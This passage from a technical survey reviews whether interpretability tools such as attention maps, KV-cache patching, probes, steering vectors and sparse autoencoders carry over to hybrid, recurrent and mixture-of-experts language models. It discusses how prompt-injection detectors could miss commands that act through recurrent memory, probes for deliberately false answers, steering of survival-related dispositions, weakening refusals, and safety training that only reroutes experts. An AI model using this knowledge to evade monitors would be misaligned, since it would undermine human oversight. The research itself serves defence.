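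Whether this counts as a break therefore depends on the method. It already does for group 1 in several leading open models, because the full attention patterns those methods were designed to analyze exist in only some layers or in none. The change is more gradual for group 2, since activations are still available but their relation to the final output is becoming more complicated. Researchers can still run all the methods in groups 4 and 5.

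Group 3 is a special case because nearly all of these changes affect how a model moves information between tokens or layers, not how many times it can process a token before writing anything. Kimi K3's 93 layers each run once per token, as in a standard transformer. Recurrent depth would run layers more than once per token, which could threaten methods that have so far kept working as attention was redesigned. The later discussion of readable reasoning covers recurrent depth and GPT-6 Astra.

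## Attention circuits and KV-cache analyses tested on hybrid and recurrent models

Since 2024, researchers have tried group 1 methods, which read attention patterns or the KV cache, on Mamba and hybrid models. How well these methods transferred depends on whether the goal was to preserve a procedure, a specific circuit or a general mechanism. A procedure survives if researchers can still run it and interpret its output. A specific circuit survives if matching components perform the same function in the new network. A general mechanism survives if the new network follows the same steps, even if different components carry them out.

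### The quantities these methods need

In a standard transformer, researchers recognise induction heads and retrieval heads by the large attention weight they place on the token they copy. Retrieval heads find a requested item in earlier text. According to *Revisiting associative recall in modern recurrent models* (2025), the formation of induction heads during training suddenly improves a model's ability to learn from examples in its prompt.

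Detectors, such as the prompt injection detector in the first section, add up the same attention weights over whole passages. Some hallucination detectors compare how much the model attends to a source document with how much it attends to its own earlier words. Researchers link an attention head to refusal by disabling its output and checking whether the model then complies with harmful requests.

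Attribution graphs trace how features inside a model influence one another and the output. They usually fix attention weights at their values from the original run. This turns attention into a fixed weighted sum that is easy to trace, but the graphs then don't show why a head attended to one token rather than another.

| Method | What it needs | Closest substitute in a linear-attention layer |
|---|---|---|
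| Finding induction and retrieval heads | The attention weight on the copied token | An implicit weight calculated from keys, queries and gates |
| Detecting prompt injection or hallucination | The total attention to a passage | A sum of implicit weights, some of which may be negative |
| Linking heads to refusal | The separate output of one head | The output of one head or channel |
| Deleting or swapping cache entries | The key and value of one token | The whole memory, which has no entry for a single token |
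| Attribution graphs | Fixed attention weights | Fixed keys, queries and gates |

The three-token example shows what an implicit weight is. With Gated DeltaNet, the query (1, 0) returned 12.06 after the third token. Expanding the update rule divides this among the three stored values:

$$12.06 = 0.738 \times 10 \;-\; 0.216 \times 20 \;+\; 0.3 \times 30.$$

The numbers 0.738, −0.216 and 0.3 act as attention weights, but they add up to 0.822 and the second token's weight is negative. Softmax weights are always positive and add up to 1, so a detector threshold chosen for them would have no clear meaning here.

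Attention weights can mislead researchers even in standard transformers. In *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two-layer transformers on sequences of matching brackets. Intuitively, a head could solve this task by attending to the last bracket still open. The models reached at least 97% accuracy, but their attention typically didn't follow this pattern. The team also proved that a layer's attention pattern can be almost random in a network that still does the task. Researchers therefore have to intervene on a component and observe the effect before they can say what it does, whether the model is a transformer or a hybrid.

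### Early tests on Mamba

Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2024), in *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models*, derived implicit weights for Mamba. For one channel, the influence of token $j$ on the output at token $i$ is

$$\tilde{\alpha}_{i,j} = C_i \left(\prod_{k=j+1}^{i} \bar{A}_k\right) \bar{B}_j.$$

Here $\bar{B}_j$ is how strongly token $j$ writes to the memory, each $\bar{A}_k$ is the fraction of the memory that remains after token $k$, and $C_i$ is how strongly token $i$ reads from it, if the memory is a single number. For example, if a token writes at strength 0.8 and the next two tokens each keep half of the memory, the first token's weight is $0.8 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.2$ when the last token reads at strength 1.

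A Mamba layer produces about a thousand times as many attention matrices as a transformer layer. One small Mamba image model has 384 channels per layer, while a comparable transformer has three heads, and each channel has a separate matrix for every number in its memory. To get a readable map, Ali and colleagues averaged over channels and then combined the layers. At similar model sizes, these maps did about as well as transformer maps on tests of explanation quality.

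The formula covered only the state-space step. *Explaining Modern Gated-Linear RNNs via a Unified Implicit Attention Formulation* (2024) added the gates and convolutions around it and extended the approach to other recurrent models. *Stateful Token Reduction for Long-Video Hybrid VLMs* (2026) gives a version for Mamba-2 in hybrids that process video. Drawing attention maps therefore carried over to these models, though it required some new mathematics. The maps alone can't show whether a particular circuit carried over, and averaging over hundreds of channels would hide a circuit that used only a few of them.

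Other researchers looked for a circuit already known from transformers. In indirect object identification, a model must complete a sentence such as "When Mark and Rebecca went to the garden, Mark gave flowers to". *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) describes how a transformer does this with "name mover" heads, which attend from the last word to "Rebecca" and copy the name. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, chose a Mamba model with 370 million parameters, the smallest that did the task well, at about 96% accuracy. They adapted existing tools, including an automatic search for important connections, and identified a circuit, which they partly explained.

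Their procedure worked on Mamba, at least in a small model, but the original circuit could not carry over because Mamba has no attention heads to do the job of the name movers. Sharma, Atkinson and Bau also extended activation patching to Mamba in 2024, to find where the model recalls facts it learned in training. These facts are stored in the weights rather than the prompt, so recalling them depends less on how a model looks up earlier tokens.

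### Retrieval heads in larger models

Bick, Xing and Gu (2025), in *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models*, compared the transformer Llama-3.1-8B with two Mamba models and a hybrid. They used MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which a model must give the letter of the right option. In Llama, they found that a Gather head condenses each option into its last token, and an Aggregate head in a later layer then selects among those tokens.

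The team removed Llama's upper layers and kept one head in each of the last two remaining layers. This model scored 66%. Disabling either head reduced the score to about 25%, the level of random guessing, but barely affected tests of knowledge that didn't require choosing a letter.

A test for the same mechanism in Mamba kept only the suspected heads in the last two layers of a shortened model and restricted which tokens they could use. Gather heads could combine tokens only within one answer option, and Aggregate heads could read only the tokens that summarised the options. Accuracy was as high as without these restrictions, so the two steps were enough.

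The general mechanism therefore survived, but Mamba's implicit attention was blurred across neighbouring tokens, and it needed more heads. With one Aggregate head, the shortened Llama reached 98% of its score, while Falcon-Mamba needed four to reach 86%. The other Mamba model, Llamba, had its Gather and Aggregate heads in the same layers as Llama's. But its developers had trained it to imitate Llama, so Falcon-Mamba is better evidence that the mechanism arises independently.

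In Zamba2, a hybrid, the Aggregate step had moved to the few softmax layers. Disabling it in nine softmax heads, while leaving every Mamba layer unchanged, reduced the MMLU score from 64.3% to 34.9%. The remaining attention heads are therefore the first place to look for this step in a hybrid.

*Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models* (Arora, Rathi and colleagues, 2025) reached a different conclusion with small models trained from scratch. The models read a list such as "A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C" and had to answer 3, the value paired with C. The team corrupted the relevant key, then restored the internal vector at a single position. If restoring it at the value's position recovers the answer, the model must have stored the key there, as an induction circuit does.

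In the largest transformer, this raised the probability of the correct answer from 5% to 100%. In the largest Mamba model, the probability stayed at about 5%, but restoring the vector at the final token raised it to 90%. Mamba relied on its short convolution, which mixes each token with the few before it, to link keys to values, and it couldn't learn the task without it. On another task, where keys and values weren't always adjacent, Mamba without the convolution learned a two-layer procedure like the transformer's.

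Bick and colleagues attribute the disagreement to Arora and colleagues' use of very shallow models and artificial tasks. The last experiment shows that a small change to a layer can determine which mechanism a network learns. Knowing that a model is a Mamba is therefore not enough to predict its circuits, and two models with similar accuracy may use different circuits.

In *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval*, Michalak and Abreu (2025) disabled attention heads in the hybrid models RecurrentGemma and Jamba, then tested whether the models could find a sentence hidden in a long text. The models never found it with all attention disabled, even when the prompt contained the text and question twice, but almost always found it with about 15% of the heads active. Michalak and Abreu conclude that the state-space layers contribute nothing to retrieval.

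This conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports. The experiment shows that these models can't retrieve without attention, but the linear-attention layers might still do something that attention depends on. To find out, researchers would have to disturb those layers and leave attention intact.

### Separating the cache from the recurrent memory

A hybrid model has a KV cache and fixed-size recurrent memories. *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models* (Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models answer a question about a context they have read when they keep only the cache or only the recurrent memories. These are the scores for Qwen3.5-4B, where 1 is perfect.

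| Task | Both kept | Only the KV cache | Only the recurrent memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up a value in a dictionary | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.00 |
| Answer in the language the context asks for | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.70 |
| Speak as the character in the context | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.49 |

Models drew exact facts from the cache, while the way they answered depended mostly on the recurrent memory. In one case, the context included an instruction to answer only in French. When greeted in English, a model with only the recurrent memory replied "Bonjour!". With only the cache, it replied "Hello!", though it could still name French as the language it should use.

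The recurrent memory kept the theme of a text better than its words. After reading a list that included "bed", "pillow" and "dream", a model with only this memory wrongly answered that "sleep" had been on the list. Qwen3.5-4B made this kind of error in 87% of cases, compared with 10% for unrelated words.

Emptying one store puts a model in a state it would never normally reach, so the team also combined the cache from one context with the recurrent memory from another. In Qwen3.5-4B, every answer took its facts from the cache's context and its language from the recurrent memory's. Falcon-H1-34B did this in about 72% of cases. Two of the larger Falcon models kept to the character slightly better with the cache alone.

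These results matter for detecting prompt injection because an injected command is also an instruction in the context. It might influence a hybrid through the recurrent memory, which an attention-based detector doesn't measure. Afendulev and colleagues didn't test attacks, and the detector that Gupta and Tembey adapted to a Qwen hybrid still recognised most of the successful attacks. But in a hybrid, low attention to an injected command is weaker evidence that the model ignored it than in a standard transformer.

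The team also found that many public implementations use a restored recurrent memory only if the next input is a single token. If a researcher supplies the whole question at once, the software silently ignores the memory and starts from zero. A KV-cache experiment on a hybrid can therefore falsely suggest that the memory holds nothing. In one model, restoring the memory had no effect on the output until the team supplied the question token by token.

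Kale, Baser and Vishwanath (2026), in *The Key Handoff*, always replaced a model's memory with one that the same model had produced for a similar prompt, so the memory was never empty. They used questions that require two lookups. For example, the model reads that the ball belongs to Alice and that Alice is in the garden, and is then asked where the ball is. It has to work out "Alice", a name the question doesn't contain, before it can find the garden.

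The team copied the final token's vector from one story into another. In the first story, Alice was in the office. In the second, she was in the garden, and Bob was in the kitchen, with his fact in the same list position as Alice's in the first story. If the vector held a finished answer, the model's output should shift towards "office". If it pointed to a list position, the output should shift towards "kitchen", and if it held Alice's name, towards "garden".

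In several hybrids, the name had the strongest effect just before the attention layer that did most of the conversion from name to answer. The linear-attention layers had carried the name to that point, and attention then used it to find the place. In Nemotron-H, attention accounted for 95% of the conversion, although only four of the 28 layers that mix tokens use attention. Eight heads in one of those four layers reproduced almost the whole effect. This supports the view that a few heads do the lookup, but it also shows that other layers supply what those heads search for.

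The linear-attention layers could sometimes do a lookup themselves. The team gave the layers after the last attention layer the memory of a story in which Alice and Bob had swapped places. In Nemotron-H, this multiplied the odds of the model answering "kitchen" rather than "garden" by 2.7. The effect was smaller in three other hybrids and absent in three more, including RecurrentGemma-9B, which Michalak and Abreu had also tested. One model showed the effect although the model it was derived from did not, so neither the architecture nor the training data is enough to predict whether a model will show it.

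In normal operation, changing the memory changed the model's output probabilities but not its top prediction. The memory plays a minor role in these tasks, but an analysis limited to attention heads would miss it. *Balancing Memory Pathways* (2026) finds a similar overall division in Qwen3.5, where attention contributes more to retrieval and the recurrent layers contribute more to ordinary text prediction.

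### How linear attention prepares a lookup

In *Who Asks, Who Answers*, Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026) studied what the linear-attention layers contribute when retrieval succeeds in two families of hybrid models, Qwen3.5 (which uses Gated DeltaNet) and Granite 4.0 (which uses Mamba-2). Their prompts contained a dictionary of eight pairs, such as "cherry=steel" and "mango=wood", followed by a question about one key.

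They first truncated Qwen3.5-9B after different layers. Retrieval stayed at chance until they kept layer 19, a softmax layer they call the reader. They then used two interventions to test the linear-attention layers in blocks, each containing the consecutive layers between two softmax layers.

In a removal, they set the output of a block's linear attention to zero. In a transplant, they ran the model on two prompts with the same dictionary but different questions. They then replaced the block's output at the final token of one prompt with its output from the other. If the block determines what the model looks up, the model should answer the other prompt's question.

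The two interventions identified different blocks. Removing the earliest one, called Encode, reduced accuracy from 1.00 to 0.01, even with every softmax layer intact, but transplanting its output had no effect. Encode preserves the identity of each token, and a linear function applied to each token separately could replace it without reducing retrieval accuracy. The same replacement made the model much worse at predicting ordinary text, so the block also has other functions.

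The block just before the reader, called Address, showed the reverse pattern. Removing it cut the reader's attention to the correct entry from 0.83 to 0.06, but accuracy stayed at 1.00 because later softmax layers compensated. Transplanting its output made the model answer the other prompt's question in 97% to 99% of cases, depending on the dictionary's format, while transplanting any other block's output never did this.

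The reader compares a query from the final token with keys from the dictionary entries. Further tests showed that the Address block matters mainly for the query. When the team recalculated the query as if the block were missing, the reader chose the right entry in only about half of the prompts. Recalculating the keys instead made almost no difference. Copying the block's recurrent memory just before the final token redirected the answer in 99% of cases, so this memory held the information about which key to look up.

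An analysis of the softmax heads alone would have found the reader and correctly shown that it copies the value, but it would not have explained why the reader looked for "mango" rather than "cherry". An attribution graph with fixed attention weights would have the same gap, because the Address block acts mainly by changing those weights.

Testing one layer at a time would also have failed, because transplanting any single layer of the Address block in Qwen3.5-9B never changed the answer. Removal alone would have wrongly suggested that the block was unimportant, since accuracy didn't fall. A safety team that disabled one component to stop a behaviour could make the same mistake if other layers can take over.

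### Moving the block between architectures

Zeng and colleagues then tested whether a block from one family could work in the other. The models represent tokens with different vectors, so the team fitted linear maps to translate between them without changing the models' weights. They removed the receiving model's Address block and used the donor's block to process the prompt instead.

| Donor and receiver | Block removed | Replaced by a linear function | Replaced by the donor's block |
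|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B into Granite4.0-1B | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.92 |
| Granite4.0-1B into Qwen3.5-0.8B | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.95 |
| Qwen3.5-9B into Granite4.0-7B | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.94 |
| Granite4.0-7B into Qwen3.5-9B | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.46 |

Qwen's block restored Granite's accuracy to 0.92 in the smaller pair and 0.94 in the larger one. The low scores for the linear function show that the fitted maps weren't responsible for the recovery. In another control, the team inserted the donor's block with its linear attention set to zero, and accuracy never exceeded 0.28.

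The last row is a partial failure. The team cut Qwen3.5-9B off after its reader so that later layers couldn't compensate. The truncated model had an accuracy of 0.75 with its own block but only 0.46 with Granite's replacement. Granite4.0-7B divides the work between two Address blocks separated by a softmax layer, and the team had to run the blocks without that layer.

This is strong evidence that two kinds of linear attention can learn the same general mechanism, as the optimistic view predicts. A shared mechanism is harder to demonstrate than the matching features that Wang and colleagues found in Pythia and Mamba. But both families are hybrids, and the experiment doesn't include a standard transformer. The result shows that a finding may carry over from one hybrid to another, which is useful if developers keep changing the type of linear attention.

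The specific circuit was less stable, even within one family. In Qwen3.5 models of up to 9 billion parameters, one Address block guided three readers. In the 27-billion-parameter model, several blocks shared this role, and the team had to transplant them together to redirect the answer. Removing all of them left accuracy at 1.00. In a mixture-of-experts model of 35 billion parameters, removing the Address blocks reduced accuracy to 0.34. Researchers would therefore have to find the circuit again in each model.

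Removal and transplantation, both familiar from transformer research, still worked with modest changes. The main one was to treat several layers as one unit. Zeng and colleagues also relate their findings to the mechanism Bick and colleagues described. Encode resembles the Gather step and the reader does the aggregation, but the Address block has no direct counterpart.

The task is much simpler than anything a safety researcher would want to monitor. Every key and value was a single token, the dictionary was short, and the answer was always in the prompt. This let the team build pairs of prompts that differed only in the question. A decision to refuse a request or deceive a user has no obvious key and may depend on many parts of a long text. The disagreement between Arora et al. and Bick et al. is another reason not to assume that a circuit found in an artificial task explains behaviour in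 ordinary use.

### Tracing influence through a recurrent memory

*DELTATRACE* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that estimates how much each word in a prompt supported or opposed a model's response. People often use attention maps for this on a standard transformer. DeltaTrace also works through Gated DeltaNet layers.

The method runs the model twice on the same fixed response, once with the original prompt and once with the relevant words masked. The difference in the response's log-probability, $\Delta F$, is the total effect to explain. DeltaTrace then works backwards through the network and divides this difference among the tokens, so that their scores $A_i$ satisfy

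$$\sum_i A_i = \Delta F.$$

Ordinary backpropagation uses the slope of each operation at one point, which describes only very small changes, but masking words causes a large change. DeltaTrace therefore uses the slope of the straight line between the two runs, which is the change in an operation's output divided by the change in its input.

In a recurrent memory, several quantities change at once. Suppose a memory holds a single number, which is 10 in the masked run and 20 in the original. The next token multiplies it by a fading factor of 0.5 in the masked run and 0.9 in the original, giving 5 and 18, a difference of 13. If the stored number changes first, it accounts for 5 of the difference and the factor for 8. If the factor changes first, it accounts for 4 and the stored number for 9. Averaging over the two orders gives 7 to the stored number and 6 to the factor, which still add up to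 13.

The 7 then passes back to the earlier tokens that wrote to the memory, and the 6 passes to the token that set the fading factor. DeltaTrace treats erasing, writing and reading similarly. At each step back, it adds a memory's influence through its own readout to its influence through later memories. An early word can therefore receive credit for an answer thousands of tokens later, even though the model kept no separate entry for that word.

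Liang and colleagues tested DeltaTrace on Qwen3.5-9B with 1,243 examples from 13 sets of retrieval and reasoning tasks, and compared it with an earlier method, FlashTrace. On HotpotQA, a set whose questions require combining several facts, DeltaTrace ranked all the necessary facts within the top 30% of the text in 96% of examples, compared with 58% for FlashTrace. The team also masked the highest-ranked words and measured how quickly the response became less likely. By this measure, DeltaTrace did better on nine of the 13 sets.

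In the hardest retrieval task, where a prompt asked for eight separate items, the method's top-scoring 10% of tokens still included only 15% of the relevant evidence, although FlashTrace found even less. The scores also depend on how words are masked and how joint effects are divided, so other reasonable choices could give different numbers.

Tracing a response back to its prompt still worked here, but only because the team derived new rules for the recurrent layer. DeltaTrace doesn't identify a circuit, so it can't show whether one survived. In principle, DeltaTrace could replace an attention map in a check for prompt injection by measuring how much an action depended on text from an untrusted email. The team didn't test this use. The method also needs a finished response and two runs of the model, whereas the attention-based detector can flag a prompt before the model answers.

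## Probes, steering vectors and sparse autoencoders on changed architectures

Probes and the other group 2 tools need less from a network than circuits do, because they don't depend on particular components. They need only an activation vector $h$ in which directions carry meaning:

$$\text{probe: } \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \text{steering: } h + c\,v, \qquad \text{sparse autoencoder: } h \approx \sum_i f_i d_i.$$

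The probe uses learned weights $w$ and a constant $b$ to turn the vector into a probability. Steering adds a direction $v$ at strength $c$. The sparse autoencoder rebuilds the vector from learned directions $d_i$, in amounts $f_i$ that are mostly zero. None of the formulas involves attention, so researchers can also apply them to a vector from a Mamba layer.

There is also reason to expect meaningful directions in other networks, because almost every kind of layer starts by multiplying its input by a matrix. Each row of that matrix measures how far the input points in one direction, so later layers can easily use information stored along a direction, whatever kind of layer produced it. Experiments are still needed to show how well the tools work on a given design.

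### The first systematic test

Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024), in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, tried three methods on Mamba and RWKV. Their closest comparison was between a 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba model and BTLM, a 3-billion-parameter transformer, because both were trained on the same text. They also compared a 7-billion-parameter RWKV model with Llama 2 at the same size.

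The first method was contrastive steering. The team used pairs of prompts that contained the same two-option question but ended with opposite answers. One question, for example, asks whether the model consents to a change that would make it use more slang. For a behaviour $z$, the steering vector at layer $\ell$ is the difference between two averages:

$$v_\ell = \mathbb{E}[h_\ell \mid z] - \mathbb{E}[h_\ell \mid \text{not } z].$$

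The subtraction cancels whatever the two sets of prompts share, such as the subject of the questions. The team computed a vector this way for each of seven behaviours, including accepting correction, wanting to survive, flattery and refusal, and added it to the residual stream at various strengths.

Steering changed the probability of a behaviour by at most 0.15 in Mamba and 0.2 in BTLM. It had little or no effect on flattery and refusal in either model. RWKV also responded less than Llama 2 on some behaviours, but more consistently from layer to layer. These figures come from the best layer for each behaviour and strength, so someone who had to choose a layer in advance would probably see smaller effects.

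Recurrent models can also be steered through the memory they carry from token to token. Paulo and colleagues calculated a steering vector for this memory by the same subtraction. The vector worked on its own, and adding it to ordinary steering slightly increased the effect. The combined effect was smaller than the sum of the two, possibly because changing the activations already changes the memory. In one example, the team changed RWKV's memory once, by the difference between "Use French" and "Write in English", just before it answered a request for a story about dogs. The model wrote the story in French. This fits the later finding by Afendulev and colleagues that the language of a hybrid's answer depends mostly on its recurrent memory.

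The second method was the tuned lens, which shows what the model would predict if it stopped at a middle layer. The simpler logit lens applies the model's final conversion from vector to token probabilities directly to the middle layer's vector. The tuned lens first corrects that vector with a matrix $A_\ell$ and an offset $b_\ell$, trained separately for each layer:

$$\text{tuned lens} = \mathrm{Norm}[A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell]\, W_U.$$

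Here Norm is the rescaling step, and $W_U$ is the matrix that gives every token in the vocabulary a score. Such lenses matter for safety because researchers have used them to recover facts that a model had been told not to reveal, as *What do your logits know?* (2026) notes.

In three Mamba models and one RWKV model, the tuned lens predicted the next token better than the logit lens at every layer, and its predictions improved steadily with depth, as they do in transformers. In Mamba's earliest layers, however, both lenses returned the most recent input token. This happens because Mamba uses the same table to turn tokens into vectors and vectors back into tokens, whereas the other models in the comparison use separate tables. A researcher could easily mistake it for an effect of the recurrent memory.

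The third method comes closest to a safety application. The team trained models on eleven tasks to answer questions correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and wrongly when it contained "Bob". They then trained probes only on easy Alice questions and tested them on hard Bob questions where Bob's answer differed from the correct one. An AUROC of 1 means the probe's outputs matched the correct answers, and 0 means they matched Bob's.

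The simplest probe, based on a difference between means, averaged 0.78 across tasks in Mamba and 0.75 in BTLM. Logistic regression, another common type, averaged 0.76 and 0.69. Scores varied widely between tasks; in Mamba, the simplest probe scored 0.98 on one task but about 0.5, the level of chance, on two of the arithmetic tasks. A detector that flagged unusual patterns in the probes' outputs did slightly worse in Mamba than in BTLM (0.82 against 0.85 for the best version).

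All three procedures therefore worked on recurrent models with little or no modification. But the team calculated new vectors, lenses and probes for each model, and never tried a transformer's probe on Mamba. The false answers also came from a short round of training tied to one name, so a model that had learned to deceive by itself might hide the truth differently.

### Inside the recurrent memory

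Sunku Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026) reported a larger steering result for state-space models in *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, but they wanted to raise test scores rather than change a model's dispositions. In a small Mamba model, they found that removing layer 20 of 24 disturbed the output hundreds of times as much as removing either neighbouring layer. They concluded that the model forces too much information through a narrow part of that layer.

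As a remedy, they multiplied the activations of the layer's 435 most important parts by five and those of another 155 by two. They chose these settings on general text, applied them unchanged to six benchmarks, and repeated the procedure on other models. The average gain across seven state-space models was 8.27%.

For the original Mamba, the paper reports an average improvement of 23.32% but a largest improvement of 17.5%, which is impossible unless the two figures use different measures. In a separate check on an instruction-following benchmark, steering the chosen parts of layer 20 did not change accuracy, which stayed at 72.5%. One of the seven models is a version of Mamba that the team had redesigned. The study gives some reason to think researchers can find influential activations in a state-space model, but it has little bearing on whether they could steer such a model away from deception.

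Wang and colleagues had already shown that sparse autoencoders work on Mamba's residual stream. Nagaraj, Joshi and Kunder (2026), in *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers via Sparse Autoencoders*, report a much stronger match with a transformer, with 99.98% of Mamba's features "aligned" with one in Pythia. But they set the threshold for alignment after looking at the scores, and the best overlap between any two features was 0.41. If each feature were active on 1,000 tokens, an overlap of 0.41 would mean they shared fewer than 600. Without scores for randomly chosen pairs, the 99.98% adds little to the earlier evidence.

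Autoencoders on the residual stream also leave out what a layer stores for later tokens. Jack Young (2026), in *WriteSAE*, built autoencoders for these stored updates in Gated DeltaNet, Mamba-2 and RWKV-7. Ordinary features have the wrong shape for the job. In Gated DeltaNet, each token writes a matrix formed from a value and a key. For the value (1, 2) and the key (3, 4), the matrix is

$$\begin{pmatrix}1\\2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}3&4\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}3&4\\6&8\end{pmatrix}.$$

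Every row of what a token writes to the memory is a multiple of that token's key. An ordinary autoencoder trained on the memory as one long list of numbers could learn a feature with the rows (3, 4) and (6, 9), which no single token could have written because the rows aren't multiples of the same vector. Young therefore required each feature to be an outer product of two vectors, which also reduced the size of each feature from 16,384 numbers to 256.

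To test a feature, Young replaced one of the model's own updates with the feature and let the model continue. In 92.4% of 4,851 cases in Qwen3.5-0.8B, this kept the output closer to the original than deleting the update did. The rate was 88.1% in a small Mamba-2 model. Deletion is a fairly easy standard to beat, since deleting every update linked to one large class of features barely affected the model's predictions on ordinary text.

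The method failed in a larger model, Qwen3.5-4B, where the feature did better than deletion only 48% of the time, even though the autoencoder reconstructed the memory more accurately than it had in the smaller model. The memory is a blend of many updates, and an autoencoder can reproduce the blend well without recovering the individual updates. RWKV-7 also gave results close to chance. Even in the small Qwen model, fewer than 1% of specific features reappeared when Young retrained the autoencoder from a different random start, so a safety team could not rely on finding the same "deception feature" twice.

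Young also steered the model by writing a chosen direction into the memory at three consecutive positions. This raised the share of continuations containing certain unlikely words from a third to 100%. The same edit had no effect in Mamba-2. Researchers can therefore edit a recurrent memory and test the results, but so far they need a different method for each type of layer and sometimes for each model size.

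Diffusion language models raise a different problem because their input mixes visible tokens with masked ones they have yet to predict. *DLM-Scope* (2026) trains separate sparse autoencoders on the two kinds of position, a choice that doesn't arise with a standard transformer.

### How routing complicates sparse autoencoders

Researchers can still train a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream of a mixture-of-experts model. *Probing Semantic Routing in Large Mixture-of-Expert Models* (2025) did so with DeepSeek-R1 to study how it routes tokens. Explaining the feed-forward step itself is harder. An autoencoder trained on the layer's final output gets only a blend of several experts' outputs, and one trained on the separate outputs, without labels for which expert produced each, treats all the experts as a single network.

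Mixture-of-experts models pose a further problem for transcoders, which are sparse substitutes for feed-forward networks, trained to predict a network's output from its input. In a dense model, a small change in the input usually produces a small change in the output, but in a mixture of experts it can make the router select a different expert. The transcoder therefore has to imitate many functions and the jumps between them.

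Bistras and Johnson (2026), in *The Router Already Knows*, solve this by giving each expert its own small set of features. They tested the idea on one layer of Gemma 4 26B-A4B, where the router selects eight of 128 experts per token. Each expert $i$ has 512 features, and at most four of them can be active:

$$\hat{y} = D_i\, \mathrm{TopK}_4\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(E_i u + b_i)\big).$$

The matrix $E_i$ measures how strongly each of the expert's features is present in the input $u$. ReLU sets negative values to zero, TopK keeps the four largest values, and $D_i$ converts those four into an estimate $\hat{y}$ of the expert's output. The input $u$ is the expert's output for an autoencoder, and the vector that all the selected experts receive for a transcoder.

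The team compared this with three other ways of allocating the features. Two ignored the expert's identity and used only its rank among the router's choices for that token. The third kept 128 sets but reshuffled which expert each set belonged to for every passage. The scores are the share of variation in the experts' outputs that the method explained, where 1 is perfect.

| Features assigned by | Autoencoder | Transcoder |
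|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.518 | 0.432 |
| Rank, with 16 times as many features per set | 0.481 | 0.347 |
| Rank, with equally large sets | 0.458 | 0.371 |
| Expert, shuffled for each passage | 0.387 | 0.118 |

Knowing which expert produced an output helped in both tasks, particularly for the transcoder. Part of the advantage arises because each expert's output can vary in at most 704 of the 2,816 dimensions, so knowing the expert already narrows the possible outputs. Bistras and Johnson also trained on only ten million tokens and did not check whether people could understand the features, so their method reconstructs the layer better but does not yet explain it.

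### Are experts easier to understand?

The division into experts could make a model easier to interpret if each expert had one clear job. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) found some support for this in *The Expert Strikes Back*. They trained probes that could use only a limited number of neurons, the individual numbers in the middle of a feed-forward network. If a probe needs just one neuron to recognise a concept, that neuron is probably devoted to that concept.

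Across 12 models and 58 concepts, single neurons in experts did better than single neurons in dense networks. The advantage was larger in models that used a smaller share of their experts. But the study searched every expert in every layer for the best result, which gave models with experts more chances to succeed. It also tested each expert only on tokens the router had sent to it, so the tokens were already partly sorted.

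Herbst and colleagues describe experts as specialists in narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in LaTeX. *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) reached a different conclusion about gpt-oss-20b. For each expert, they found the 20 autoencoder features that best predicted when the router would select it, and grouped the features by meaning into about 50 clusters. An expert with a single subject would have all 20 in one cluster, while random assignment would spread them over about 17. On average, each expert's features were spread over 11.3 clusters, so most experts seem to serve many unrelated purposes.

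Lasy and colleagues suggest two reasons. First, an expert can handle two unrelated subjects without much confusion because they rarely occur together. Second, developers usually train the router to use all experts about equally, so when a batch of training text covers only a few subjects, the router has to spread each subject over many experts.

The two studies may disagree because they measured different things. Lasy and colleagues asked what predicts an expert's selection, while Herbst and colleagues looked at the passages where an expert contributed most to the residual stream. A router can select an expert that then adds very little. Someone monitoring a model for a dangerous subject should therefore not treat the selection of a particular expert as a reliable sign of that subject.

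### Does safety behaviour sit in a few experts?

If a few experts were responsible for refusing harmful requests, developers could monitor and protect them closely, but damage to those few could also disable refusal. Marbut, Wheeler and Olson (2026), in *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, found that this concentration can be an artefact of how experts are counted. In gpt-oss-20b, a handful of experts appear to specialise in harmful prompts when only the router's first choice for each token is counted. But the model uses four of its 32 experts for each token, and the first choice has only 1.1 times the weight of the fourth. When the researchers counted all four, the pattern largely disappeared.

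They also confirmed that people with access to a model's internals can weaken refusals in a mixture-of-experts model, as in a dense one. The components responsible for refusing were spread unevenly over several layers and experts, and some were outside the experts.

In *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026) give more weight to individual experts. They found that ordinary safety training can succeed merely by teaching the router to send harmful requests to experts that already refuse them, leaving the experts responsible for harmful answers unchanged. When they restored the original routing in a model trained this way, its safety gains collapsed.

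The RASA method identifies the experts involved in harmful answers and retrains only those, with the router frozen. It then trains the router separately to treat disguised harmful requests more like plain ones. On three models with 1 to 47 billion parameters, this gave nearly perfect protection against the single-message attacks tested, and further tests confirmed that the selected experts were responsible for the improvement.

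Both teams tested OLMoE and Mixtral, so a difference between models doesn't explain the disagreement. More likely, changing a small group of experts can be a good way to repair a model even if refusal also depends on many other parts. For developers, the exact number of experts matters less than the risk that a mixture of experts passes a safety test because training changed its routing. A later change to the router could then undo the protection.

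### When layer outputs no longer simply add up

Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4 have both changed the residual stream. The effect is easiest to see in the logit lens. In a standard transformer with $L$ layers, the final scores are

$$\mathrm{Norm}\Big[h_\ell + \sum_{m > \ell} F_m\Big] W_U,$$

where $h_\ell$ is the vector after layer $\ell$ and $F_m$ is what each later layer $m$ adds. The logit lens sets the sum to zero and keeps the rest. This is reasonable because $h_\ell$ would reach the top unchanged if the later layers added nothing.

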